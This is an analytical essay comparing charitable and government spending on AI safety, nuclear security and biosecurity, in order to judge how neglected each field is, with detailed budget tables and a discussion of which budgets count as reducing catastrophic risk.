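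In 2025 AI safety received about 16 times as much charitable money as nuclear security and nearly nine times as much as the known biosecurity grants. AI safety is therefore the least neglected of the three fields if only charity counts. Its lead over nuclear security remains even with the least favourable numbers, since Coefficient Giving alone gave AI safety $351 million in 2025, four times what all nuclear donors gave in their best recorded year. The lead over biosecurity is less certain, but other donors would need to have given biosecurity about $500 million in 2025 to close the gap. The total could plausibly reach that sum only if it included ordinary global health grants, and the comparison would then be unfair unless the AI total were also broadened.

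### The OpenAI Foundation's mixed grants

The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants through the programme, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. The bulletin's $250 million is an estimate for the whole year, and the AI safety total includes all of it.

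It is unclear how much of the foundation's $250 million should count as AI safety, but the ranking is the same however the money is divided. If all of it counts, charities are expected to give AI safety about 12 times as much in 2026 as Coefficient Giving had given biosecurity by September. If the foundation splits the money equally between its four areas, and only the model-safety quarter counts as AI safety and only the biological quarter as biosecurity, the ratio is about 8. If all of it goes to biosecurity, the ratio is 4.

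Some of these grants may belong under both AI safety and biological risk. Work to stop people from using AI to design a pathogen reduces both risks and takes up an opportunity in both fields, so an estimate of either field's neglectedness should include it. A combined total should count it only once. This overlap probably extends well beyond one foundation, since *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reported in 2024 that even people working on biological risk were paying a lot of attention to AI.

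### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture and a critic of the field, has mapped the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI and their donors. She put the donors' giving at more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her later map totals $2.879 billion, including both past and projected donations.

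Her total can't be compared with another field's annual budget. Dividing $2.879 billion by the $35 million that nuclear security gets in a year would suggest a ratio of 82 to 1, when the ratio for 2025 was 16 to 1. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces Manifund's grants database, gives a similar total of $2.8 billion, from more than 4,500 grants since 2003. This only weakly supports her number, because the two totals cover different things. Trace also includes rough estimates for funders that don't report their donations, and Manifund mostly uses AI to sort grants by cause, which it warns may introduce errors.

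A cumulative total is still useful for judging how many easy opportunities remain. Nuclear donors gave $313 million between 2016 and 2021, about a ninth of Trace's total for AI safety, but they have been giving for much longer. If they had given $47 million a year for the four decades covered by Carnegie's grants, their total would be about $1.9 billion, and charities would have put only about one and a half times as much into AI safety as into nuclear security.

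### What the reversal means for a donor

MacArthur's departure makes the next dollar more valuable, but how much depends on whether government and charitable money pay for the same work. The departure removed $15 million of the $47 million in charitable funding. Under logarithmic returns, that makes the next dollar 47% more valuable if only charitable money counts, but only about 1.5% more valuable if we also count the $1 billion of quality-adjusted government spending in 80,000 Hours' nuclear profile.

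Whether to use the charitable total or the combined total, which includes government and company spending, depends on the grant. The charitable total is the better guide for a campaign against a government's new missile. A donor paying for better locks on a uranium store should use the combined total, because governments already fund such work on a far larger scale.

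## Which nuclear budgets reduce nuclear risk

The combined nuclear total depends almost entirely on which government budgets are counted. A strict count comes to about $4 billion a year, while a generous one exceeds $120 billion because it includes spending on the weapons themselves.

### Five layers of spending

By far the largest nuclear budgets are for weapons and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. *Premeditated* (2026), the latest yearly count by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), puts spending by the nine nuclear-armed states at $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19% from 2024. The United States spent $69.2 billion of this, China $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion.

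About a quarter of that total depends on assumptions about six countries that publish little. ICAN's figure for China is 4% of an outside estimate of the military budget, a share taken from reports published in 2011 and 2020. If the true share were 8%, the world total would rise by $13.5 billion. The American figure is firmer, although $49.2 billion of it is what the Pentagon requested, which may differ from what it spent. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) also starts from budget requests and gives $65.9 billion for the same year. It projects $946 billion over the decade, or about $95 billion a year, including $129 billion for likely cost overruns.

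A second category of spending covers safety, security and command systems for existing weapons. The Congressional Budget Office puts US command, communications and early-warning systems at $14.1 billion in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has another $1.7 billion in 2026 for guarding its sites and moving weapons and material between them.

The third layer is preventing proliferation and securing bomb material. NNSA's account for this work has $2.37 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency adds about $1 billion, according to the list in 80,000 Hours' 2024 profile.

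Inspection bodies and diplomacy, the last two layers, are much smaller, at about $350 million and $18 million on the same list. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, gives a newer figure of $9.1 billion for the part of the department he runs, but that pays for five bureaus, including the ones for counterterrorism and drug enforcement, so it doesn't show how much goes to nuclear diplomacy.

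| Layer | Amount | Year | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and delivery systems | $118.8 billion | 2025 | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Command, communications and early warning | $14.1 billion | 2025 | United States |
| Guarding and moving weapons | $1.7 billion | 2026 | United States |
| Nonproliferation and securing material | $3.4 billion | 2026 and about 2024 | United States |
| Inspection bodies | about $0.35 billion | about 2024 | International |
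| Arms-control diplomacy | about $0.02 billion | about 2024 | State Department bureau and UN office |

(The first row probably contains most of the second and third, so the column does not add up to a world total.)

For 2027, NNSA has asked for 35% more for weapons and 1% more for nonproliferation than in 2026. The 35% overstates the increase because its 2026 base leaves out $3.9 billion that a separate law gave the weapons account, most of which NNSA planned to commit that year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) includes that money in its 2026 figure, which brings the increase down to about 13%. The House Armed Services Committee has backed the agency's full request of $32.8 billion, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing. Nonproliferation had $2.40 billion in 2025, according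 to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, so the 2027 request would leave it slightly below its 2025 level even before adjusting for inflation.

Within that flat budget, money is moving towards emergency response. The programme that secures nuclear material abroad and catches smugglers would lose 26% in 2027, which NNSA says is because it still has extra money from 2026. Counterterrorism and incident response would gain 29%. The response teams guard big public events such as the 2026 World Cup, which may well prevent a terrible attack but has almost no effect on the risk of war between nuclear powers. A quality adjustment would discount this work heavily.

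### Do weapons budgets count because deterrence prevents war?

The argument for counting them has four premises:

1. A government is less likely to start a major war if it expects nuclear retaliation.
2. It will expect retaliation only if enough of the other side's weapons would survive a surprise attack.
3. Keeping such a force costs money every year, because submarines, missiles and warheads wear out.
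4. The weapons prevent more harm than they cause.

If all four claims are true, a weapons budget reduces catastrophic risk, and leaving it out of the spending count makes nuclear risk look far more neglected than it is.

The first premise, that nuclear weapons deter adversaries, is official American policy. *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (Congressional Budget Office, 2013) quotes the government's 2010 policy review, which held that the weapons "play an essential role in deterring potential adversaries". The main evidence is that nobody has used one in war since 1945. *Nuclear safety/security* (Rockwell, 2023) asked why donors in the effective altruism movement gave the subject so little attention. David Manheim replied that the long record of non-use suggests the situation is somewhat stable, but he also credited strong norms against nuclear use. The record supports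 the premise only weakly, because seventy or eighty years of non-use could also be the result of those norms or of luck.

The second premise, if true, justifies some weapons much better than others. Missile submarines are the hardest to find, so they are the most likely to survive an attack. The United States budgeted $34.3 billion for long-range nuclear forces in 2025, including $17.4 billion for these submarines. The case for land-based missiles is instead that an attacker would have to destroy several hundred scattered silos. Jackson Wagner, another commenter in Rockwell's thread, mentions the possibility that scrapping this "nuclear sponge" would make a war more destructive, and says that many experts are very unsure what unilateral cuts would do.

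The third premise is plausible because American delivery systems are ageing, and nearly all will need refurbishment or replacement within two decades. However, spending is a poor measure of the deterrence it buys. In 2020, the Sentinel programme, which will replace the land-based missiles, was estimated to cost $78 billion. By 2024 the estimate had risen to $141 billion, in constant dollars, for the same 659 missiles. The extra $63 billion presumably adds little deterrence because it buys no more missiles, but a raw spending total would include all of it.

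The fourth premise is the weakest, because without nuclear weapons there could be no nuclear war. Nobody has good numbers for this trade-off, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose nuclear weapons halve the yearly chance of a war between great powers, from 1% to 0.5%, but raise the likely death toll of such a war from 50 million to 500 million. Expected deaths then rise from 500,000 to 2.5 million a year. To keep expected deaths at 500,000, the weapons would have to cut the chance of war to 0.1%. Anyone who cares most about human extinction would put even more weight on the size of the war and less on its frequency.

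A defender can answer that no country can abolish everyone's weapons, so each must choose between staying armed and disarming alone. That is a fair point about what a single government should do, but a weaker argument for adding up nine budgets, because much of what each state buys is protection against what the others have bought. ICAN argues that nuclear-armed governments justify their arsenals by citing a dangerous world without taking responsibility for having made it dangerous. DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, blames restraint instead. He told the Senate that China expanded its arsenal while a treaty held the United States and Russia back. Whoever is right, the stockpiles are growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that militaries held about 9,745 warheads for potential use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

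The result of the purpose test depends on how far you trust stated purposes. If a declared aim of preventing war is enough, all $118.8 billion spent on nuclear weapons counts, including North Korea's share. A strict test excludes this spending, because governments buy nuclear weapons mainly to protect their own countries and allies, not to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The test has to be equally strict for AI. If spending on missiles counts because their owners want peace, so does a company's spending on a powerful AI model that it builds to stay ahead of a less careful rival.

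The effect test depends on the net reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. It could be large or negative. A negative value should count as zero in the total, because neglectedness is about opportunities that someone has already taken, and spending on a missile that makes war more likely uses up none of them. Even a missile that does keep the peace leaves most of a donor's options open. For example, a new submarine doesn't make it harder to find a useful hotline or inspection to fund. That seems a good reason to leave weapons budgets out when judging what another charitable dollar would do, whatever one thinks of deterrence.

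Wagner makes a better case for counting a small part of the military. He points out that the military employs a lot of people to work out what to do about nuclear weapons and war. Some of them presumably look for ways to avoid war, and they do use up opportunities to reduce nuclear risk, but no budget lists them separately.

### Locks, satellites, interceptors and old warheads

A coded lock that stops a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a warhead easily passes both tests, but its cost is hard to find in the budget. NNSA's weapons account has nine budget lines, and none is for locks or other safety devices. Their cost is probably included in the $5.9 billion for managing the stockpile. That line pays for modernising, maintaining and dismantling warheads, so counting all of it in order to include the locks would also count a great deal of weapons work.

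Early warning cost the United States $6.7 billion in 2025, and the Space Force plans many more satellites for tracking missiles. The Congressional Budget Office says these systems are meant to detect attacks and rule out false alarms. Ruling out false alarms lowers the risk of accidental war. The effect of detecting attacks is less clear, because it also lets a president fire before incoming missiles land, and a mistaken alarm is most dangerous when leaders are ready to do that. The same satellites do both jobs, so the cost can't be split. On balance, a government that can check an alarm is probably safer than one that can't, which favours counting early warning under the effect test, at some discount.

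Missile defence is harder to count as spending that reduces nuclear risk. In 2014 the United States budgeted $10.6 billion for defences against nuclear attack, nearly all of it against ballistic missiles, and $3.2 billion for threat reduction and arms control. Interceptors might save a city from a single missile launched by a small nuclear state, but they would stop only a few from a country with hundreds, and that country could respond by building more. The purpose is again national protection, and the Congressional Budget Office keeps missile defence separate from the cost of nuclear forces. It is reasonable to leave it out of all but the most generous total.

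Dismantling old warheads has a modest effect on nuclear risk. Of the 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, about 2,400 were outside the military stockpiles. Dismantling one of those barely changes the chance of war this year, because no commander was relying on it. It does remove a warhead that could be stolen, and it makes a later build-up slower.

Budgets for the "nuclear legacy" contain very little work that reduces nuclear risk. For the decade from 2014, the Congressional Budget Office projected $74 billion of legacy costs, including $67 billion for cleaning up contaminated sites and $3 billion for dismantling weapons and paying some contractors' pensions. Clean-up protects people nearby from pollution but does not reduce the risk of war, so counting the whole legacy budget as spending on nuclear risk would be a mistake. Disposing of plutonium from old weapons is more relevant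 to risk, but in May 2025 an executive order halted the American programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium.

### Arms-control staff and the end of New START

The smallest layer lost many of its staff in 2025. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced plans to cut the State Department's US-based staff by 15%. The reorganization would also merge the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus (Kimball, 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). Layoffs in July removed the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree*. A newly retired diplomat wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that offices handling disarmament talks and the nuclear challenges from Iran and North Korea "were wiped out". Members of Congress wrote to Rubio that they were gravely concerned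 by reports that the department had also lost senior experts on nuclear testing and verification (Office of Rep. Garamendi).

The reorganisation has defenders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the department had always favoured its regional desks over arms control, and that a reform could give arms control more influence, though questions remained about programmes and staff. DiNanno said in March 2026 that the two old bureaus had often been at odds. He reported that in just over six months the merged bureau had brought one agreement on civil nuclear cooperation into force and finished negotiating with five more partners. Those agreements can include useful safeguards, but they govern trade in nuclear power, so they are weak evidence that the department could still negotiate limits on weapons.

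This barely changes spending totals. If the State Department had closed its $8 million arms control bureau, the strict count of about $4 billion would have fallen by 0.2%. Salaries greatly understate the importance of the few dozen people who know how to verify a warhead limit, and a donor who looked only at the total would not notice their departure.

The same is true of treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, and that the United States had not replied by then. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that both sides have lost information about each other's forces and a regular channel for discussing problems, and that each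 may now plan for the worst. DiNanno countered that the treaty had no provision for another extension and was a bad deal anyway, because it ignored China's weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* described reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking as somewhat hopeful, but noted that both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

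DiNanno's complaint about coverage is a good argument for a wider treaty, but a weaker one for having no limits in the meantime. The treaty matters for neglectedness because it limited weapons at little cost, so its expiry leaves donors and diplomats with more to do without noticeably changing any of the budgets above. Whether the next dollar has become more valuable also depends on tractability, which has probably fallen, because a plan for inspections is worth little until Washington and Moscow want one.

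### Narrow, middle and broad totals

| Total | What it includes | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Nonproliferation, securing material, inspection bodies and arms-control diplomacy | about $3.7 billion |
| Middle | The narrow total plus command, communications, early warning, and guarding and moving weapons | about $20 billion |
| Broad | The narrow total plus all spending on nuclear weapons | about $123 billion |

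The narrow total is suitable if spending is counted by its purpose. It falls within the older 80,000 Hours range of $1 billion to $10 billion, but it is built entirely from named budgets. It is too low in that it omits what governments other than the American one spend on securing their own nuclear material. It is also too generous, because much of the money goes to countering terrorism and smuggling. Counting only the inspection bodies, the diplomats and NNSA's $212 million programme for nonproliferation and arms control would leave about $0.6 billion, which still includes some spending on reactor safety and export licensing.

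The middle total is a rough upper limit for the effect test, provided that deterrence itself is not counted. The added money is all American except for about $445 million that the French company Thales earned in 2025 for command and communications work on France's arsenal. Russia and China must also spend a good deal on similar systems, but no usable figure exists. Leaving them out lowers the total, but counting the included systems in full may overstate it, because they also help governments to fight a nuclear war. If only half the cost of command, communications and early warning counts, the middle total drops to about $13 billion.

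Only someone who accepts all four premises about deterrence should use the broad total. It is 33 times the narrow one, so if returns are logarithmic, using it would make an extra dollar look one thirty-third as valuable as it does under the narrow total. The broad total still leaves out missile defence, which would have added more than $10 billion even at 2014 prices.

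## Which health and defence budgets reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic

Most biosecurity budgets cover several threats at once. A state laboratory that tests for seasonal flu can also test for bird flu, anthrax or an engineered virus. It uses the same technicians and machines for all four, and no budget divides their cost among the threats. The spending total is large if it includes the laboratory's full cost, but almost nothing if it includes only the work on engineered viruses.

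Spending on the same work can also be classified differently over time. *Follow the money*, a study of global health security funding, found that governments responding to COVID-19 invested heavily in areas previously considered general health care. The study classified that money as health security because it was meant to fight a pandemic. Under this rule, funding for the same hospital ward could count as general health care in 2019 and as health security in 2020.

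### The main American health budgets

Two agencies in the US health department run the best-known programmes. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is responsible for medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and tests for use in emergencies. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for their development, Project BioShield buys them, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases and gives health departments grants to prepare for emergencies.

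The figures below are in millions of dollars. The final 2026 amounts for ASPR's programmes come from its operating plan (ASPR, 2026), and the 2027 amounts come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* and the matching CDC table.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
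| Pandemic influenza (ASPR) | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital preparedness grants (ASPR) | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Public health preparedness grants (CDC) | 735 | 735 | 350 |
| Global public health protection (CDC) | 293 | 293 | 293 |
| Emerging infectious diseases (CDC) | 266 | 276 | 304 |

Most of these budgets held steady or rose slightly in 2026. The large cuts are in President Trump's request for 2027, and some are smaller than they look. BARDA would lose $396 million, but about $105 million of that is staff costs moving to a new management budget, so its programmes would lose about $291 million, or 28%. The stockpile's apparent loss also reflects salaries moving to the new budget.

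The 2027 budget request would cut combined funding for the hospital programme and CDC's preparedness grants from $975 million in 2026 to $350 million. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), from an association of blood banks and related medical services, explains that the hospital programme would end and its work would shift to the CDC grants, which would themselves be cut by more than half.

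By contrast, the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would rise from $10 million to $327 million. Most of the extra $317 million would probably go to making drug ingredients, antibiotics and intravenous fluids in the United States, because that is the only large increase ASPR describes. Domestic factories would help if a pandemic cut off imports, but they would do little to prevent one, so most of this increase may not belong in a biosecurity total.

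Congress seems unlikely to accept the whole request. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, writes that Congress last year rejected a similar plan to cut and reorganise the health department and will clearly do so again. The Senate Appropriations Committee has its own 2027 bill, accompanied by an *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. In the meantime a stopgap law funds the government, apparently until 11 December 2026, judging by the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). The 2026 figures are therefore the best guide to current spending.

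Federal health agencies think these budgets are far too small. They estimate that BARDA needs $33.2 billion over the next three years, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, about six times the $5.3 billion it would get at 2026 levels. (The $5.3 billion works out to $1.8 billion a year, more than BARDA's own line in the table, so it presumably includes money from other lines such as BioShield.) Agencies have a reason to give high estimates of their own needs, but a gap this large suggests that BARDA has many projects it can't afford.

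Much of that money would go to threats that are serious but unlikely to endanger civilisation. In ASPR's (2026) budget plan for countermeasures through 2029, pandemic flu gets the largest investment of any single threat, followed by drugs against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These bacteria kill many people, but they usually spread too slowly to cause a sudden global collapse. An engineered virus would probably be a "Disease X", a dangerous pathogen that nobody has identified yet. BARDA's programme for Disease X had $10 million in 2026, less than 1% of BARDA's budget.

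### What the Johns Hopkins series counted

The US government doesn't keep its own total of biodefence spending, so for years researchers at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security compiled one by going through agency budgets line by line. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) used budget summaries, agencies' detailed justifications to Congress, and direct contact with agency staff. They included a programme if biodefence was its only goal or a significant one. They left out general disaster programmes that didn't mention biodefence, money only for pandemic flu, and equipment useful only to soldiers.

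The proposed budget for 2014 came to $6.69 billion by these rules. Sell and Watson then split it in two:

- **Biodefence only:** $835 million, or 12%, for programmes that deal entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. Examples are BioWatch, which looks for biological agents released in an attack, and work to give former bioweapons scientists new research.
- **Several goals:** $5.86 billion, or 88%, for programmes with at least one major element aimed at biodefence. Examples are the hospital preparedness grants and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' research, which includes basic studies of how infections and immunity work.

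The health department had $4.1 billion of the total, but only $255 million of that was for biodefence alone.

The $835 million is a poor measure of spending on the worst biological risks because it covers every kind of deliberate attack, even anthrax attacks, but excludes natural pandemics, however deadly. A donor worried about catastrophic pandemics would want to remove some of the anthrax money and add some of the flu money.

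Figures for a single year can also be misleading. Spending on biodefence alone appears to jump from $615 million in 2008 to $2.8 billion in 2009, then fall to $435 million in 2010. Nearly all of the jump comes from a $2.2 billion payment to BioShield that was meant to last five years. Similarly, most of the increase proposed for 2014 was for a new laboratory to study animal diseases, including some that can infect people.

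Later editions covered a wider field called health security, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and major disasters. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated the total at $12.9 billion for 2017. Applying their percentages gives these amounts:

| Category | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| General preparedness, countermeasures for several threats, and prevention of attacks | over 50% | over $6.5 billion |
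| Radiological and nuclear threats | about 20% | about $2.6 billion |
| Biosecurity against bioterrorism | about 13% | about $1.7 billion |
| Pandemic flu and emerging diseases | 10% | about $1.3 billion |
| Chemical threats | about 3% | about $0.4 billion |

The series lists about $1.7 billion for biosecurity alone, or $3 billion including pandemic flu and emerging diseases. Using the full $12.9 billion as the biosecurity total would include about $2.6 billion of nuclear work, some of which might also appear in the nuclear total. The wider definition probably explains most of the apparent doubling from $6.69 billion three years earlier.

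*Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson et al., 2018) continued the series. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, still had to rely on non-governmental data for its figure of $13.6 billion, and complained that the government itself had no clear answer. These totals are too old to use for 2026, but the classification is still useful. It shows that most of the money serves several purposes, so the result depends mainly on how an estimator counts the shared programmes.

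### Military and international money

The Pentagon's share is especially hard to separate. Sell and Watson found $1.16 billion for civilian biodefence in the Pentagon's proposed 2014 budget, including $306 million for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to work on laboratory safety, research and disease surveillance with other countries. The narrow nuclear total includes about $1 billion for that agency. If the agency still spends a similar amount on biology, about $300 million of that belongs in the biosecurity total instead.

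Protective suits and vaccines for troops are harder to classify. They are meant to keep an army fighting after a biological attack, so they fail a strict purpose test. But a vaccine developed for soldiers might also protect everyone else, so it could partly count under the effect test.

Several international bodies focus more clearly on outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives grants to poorer countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccine development, and the World Health Organization's emergency programme helps countries detect and respond to outbreaks. According to *Follow the money*, these and similar organisations are likely to increase the size of the field.

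The smallest of these budgets supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put this budget at $1.4 million a year in 2020. The treaty has no inspectors comparable to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. As with New START, the cost of the staff is a poor measure of the agreement's value. But a budget this small suggests that a few million dollars could make a noticeable difference if governments wanted a stronger treaty.

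### Vaccine platforms, hospital beds, sewage and risky experiments

A vaccine platform is a way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease by changing one component. A company that builds one to sell seasonal flu vaccines isn't trying to prevent a catastrophe, so its spending fails the purpose test. The spending could still have a large effect, because the company's factory might produce a vaccine against a new virus months earlier than a factory built for a single product. ASPR's pandemic flu money passes the purpose test and pays partly for better manufacturing, but it would do little against other diseases if the equipment works only for flu. The effect test should therefore give more weight to adaptable technology, whatever disease it was built for.

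Hospital surge capacity is the ability to treat many more patients than usual. The preparedness grants fund it for hurricanes and bombings as well as outbreaks, so only part of the money passes the purpose test. How much it helps depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose the grants allow hospitals to find 50,000 extra beds. If an outbreak produces 40,000 extra patients, all of them get a bed. If a pandemic produces 5 million at its peak, only 1% do. This is a good reason to discount surge capacity heavily for the very worst pandemics. Plans that keep doctors and nurses healthy would deserve a smaller discount, because hospitals can't treat anyone without staff.

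The United States began monitoring wastewater to track COVID-19, and the programme now also helps track measles and bird flu. The government spent more than $500 million of pandemic relief money on it between 2021 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. Congress hasn't given it dedicated regular funding, so the health department has kept it going with leftover relief money. In June 2026, The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* warned that the programme might shrink from the autumn. The American Society for Microbiology and other groups have asked Congress for at least $120 million for 2027, about the same as the average yearly spending from 2021 to 2024.

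Most of this work looks for known diseases. That helps with ordinary public health, but a test for measles won't find an engineered virus. Metagenomic sequencing might, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of searching for a particular pathogen. CDC's 2027 request includes it at ports of entry as part of the Biothreat Radar project, and would add about $45 million to the budgets for advanced molecular detection and for travel and port health. These seem much better candidates for a catastrophic-risk total than routine sewage tests, though they would save lives only if someone acted on the warnings they produced.

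Some researchers make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They may want to learn which mutations would let an animal virus spread between people, so that surveillance teams can watch for those mutations and vaccine developers can start work earlier. This research can easily pass the purpose test, but passing the effect test is harder because the modified virus could escape from the laboratory or someone could copy the published method. Suppose a project lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 1 in 100,000 through better warning, but raises it by 3 in 100,000 through accidents and misuse. The project makes a catastrophe more likely overall, so its funding should count as zero, as should funding for a missile that makes war more likely. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect. The research would probably be a small part of a large infectious disease budget,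 so excluding it changes the total very little.

### How far to discount general health spending

The share of general health spending counted as preventing catastrophic pandemics can affect the total more than any of the budgets above. The world spends roughly $10 trillion a year on health, so counting even 0.1% of it adds about $10 billion.

There are good reasons to use an even steeper discount. Most health care treats cancer, heart disease, injuries and other conditions that can't cause pandemics. The US Vaccines for Children programme, for example, will cost about $6.1 billion in 2026. It prevents a great deal of illness, but a measles vaccine gives no protection against a new virus. Hospitals also reach their limits quickly in an extreme outbreak, as the example of the 5 million patients shows. And paying for more ordinary care leaves most of the specialised work undone. A country can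 double its number of clinics without developing a better mask or a test for unknown viruses, so a donor has just as many opportunities to fund those as before.

The case against a heavy discount is that every pandemic response depends on ordinary health systems. A new vaccine needs refrigerators, records and people to give injections, and Vaccines for Children helps maintain some of these. The Trust for America's Health briefing *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025) makes a similar point about CDC's preparedness grants, which help health departments deal with disasters, terrorism and outbreaks, often at the same time.

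*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a World Bank estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. These measures would help whether an outbreak began naturally, by accident or in an attack. If the estimate is even roughly right, spending on basic laboratories and veterinary services deserves a good deal of weight.

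But the estimate is about pandemics in general, most of which would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Better veterinary services might catch an animal virus early but do nothing about one that a terrorist releases in several airports at once. The estimate also concerns a specific set of missing basics, so it doesn't justify counting a new cancer ward in a rich country. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had measured how much the nearly $13 billion of US health security spending reduced the chance of any kind of pandemic.

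The most sensible approach is to separate the parts of the health system that detect and contain outbreaks from the rest. Spending on public health laboratories, outbreak investigators and emergency stockpiles should count at a moderate discount. Ordinary hospital care should count for close to nothing, because weighting it by a fairly generous guess about its benefit in a catastrophe would produce a figure far larger than the spending donors are trying to compare.

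### Three totals for biosecurity

| Total | What it includes | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | BARDA, BioShield, pandemic flu and two small ASPR programmes for pandemic preparedness and dangerous pathogens | about $2.2 billion |
| Middle | The narrow total plus the stockpile, preparedness grants and CDC's work to detect and respond to outbreaks | about $5.3 billion |
| Broad | All spending worldwide on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks | about $130 billion |

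The narrow total applies the purpose test loosely to 2026 budgets. It probably overstates spending on the worst pandemics, because BARDA and BioShield also prepare for threats that don't spread from person to person. If only half of their money is relevant to catastrophic pandemics, the total falls to about $1.3 billion, close to Lewis's guess of $1 billion.

The narrow total for biosecurity is also too low, because it covers only one American agency. If the Pandemic Fund, CEPI and the World Health Organization's emergency programme together spend $1.5 billion a year, including them would raise the total to $3.7 billion, the same as the narrow total for nuclear risk. Moving the Pentagon's biological work out of the nuclear total would then make the biosecurity total slightly larger, so the two fields are too close to rank by this rule.

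The middle total adds $1 billion for the stockpile, $975 million in grants to health departments and hospitals, and about $1.1 billion for CDC programmes such as global health protection, flu planning and pathogen sequencing. This total fits the effect test but counts shared programmes in full. A moderate discount for them would reduce it to perhaps $4 billion, though including research at the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's programmes would raise it again. The equivalent nuclear total is about $20 billion, so biosecurity looks roughly four times as neglected by this rule. With the discounted nuclear total of $13 billion, it looks about two and a half times as neglected.

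The broad total comes from an estimate in 80,000 Hours' pandemic profile and is about 60 times the narrow one. It is appropriate only if the estimate of biosecurity's importance is equally broad. The profile's figure of $27 billion for US biodefence in 2026 is below the broad total but about five times the middle total, even though the middle total also covers the US government in 2026.

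## Government spending on AI safety

Britain and the United States run the two best-documented government bodies for AI safety, with a combined budget of less than $100 million a year. That is under a twentieth of the narrow total for biosecurity. Most other governments publish only a staffing plan or a multi-year sum, so a world total has to include some estimates.

### The British and American institutes

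The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading models before release, briefs officials in Britain and allied countries, and carries out and funds AI safety research. In its spending memorandum, DSIT (2026) plans £60 million for the institute's research and development in 2026–27, or about $81 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is £9 million less than the year before, and the department does not treat it as a firm commitment. According to DSIT's annual report, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

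The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, tied its work to national security and protecting citizens from crime. The work still seems to cover loss of control, since DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute* warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control and misuse are both catastrophic risks from AI, so nearly all of the £60 million passes the purpose test.

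The American equivalent, also called an AI safety institute until 2025, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but capped CAISI's share at $10 million, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The previous administration's 2025 budget request had included $50 million for CAISI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*.

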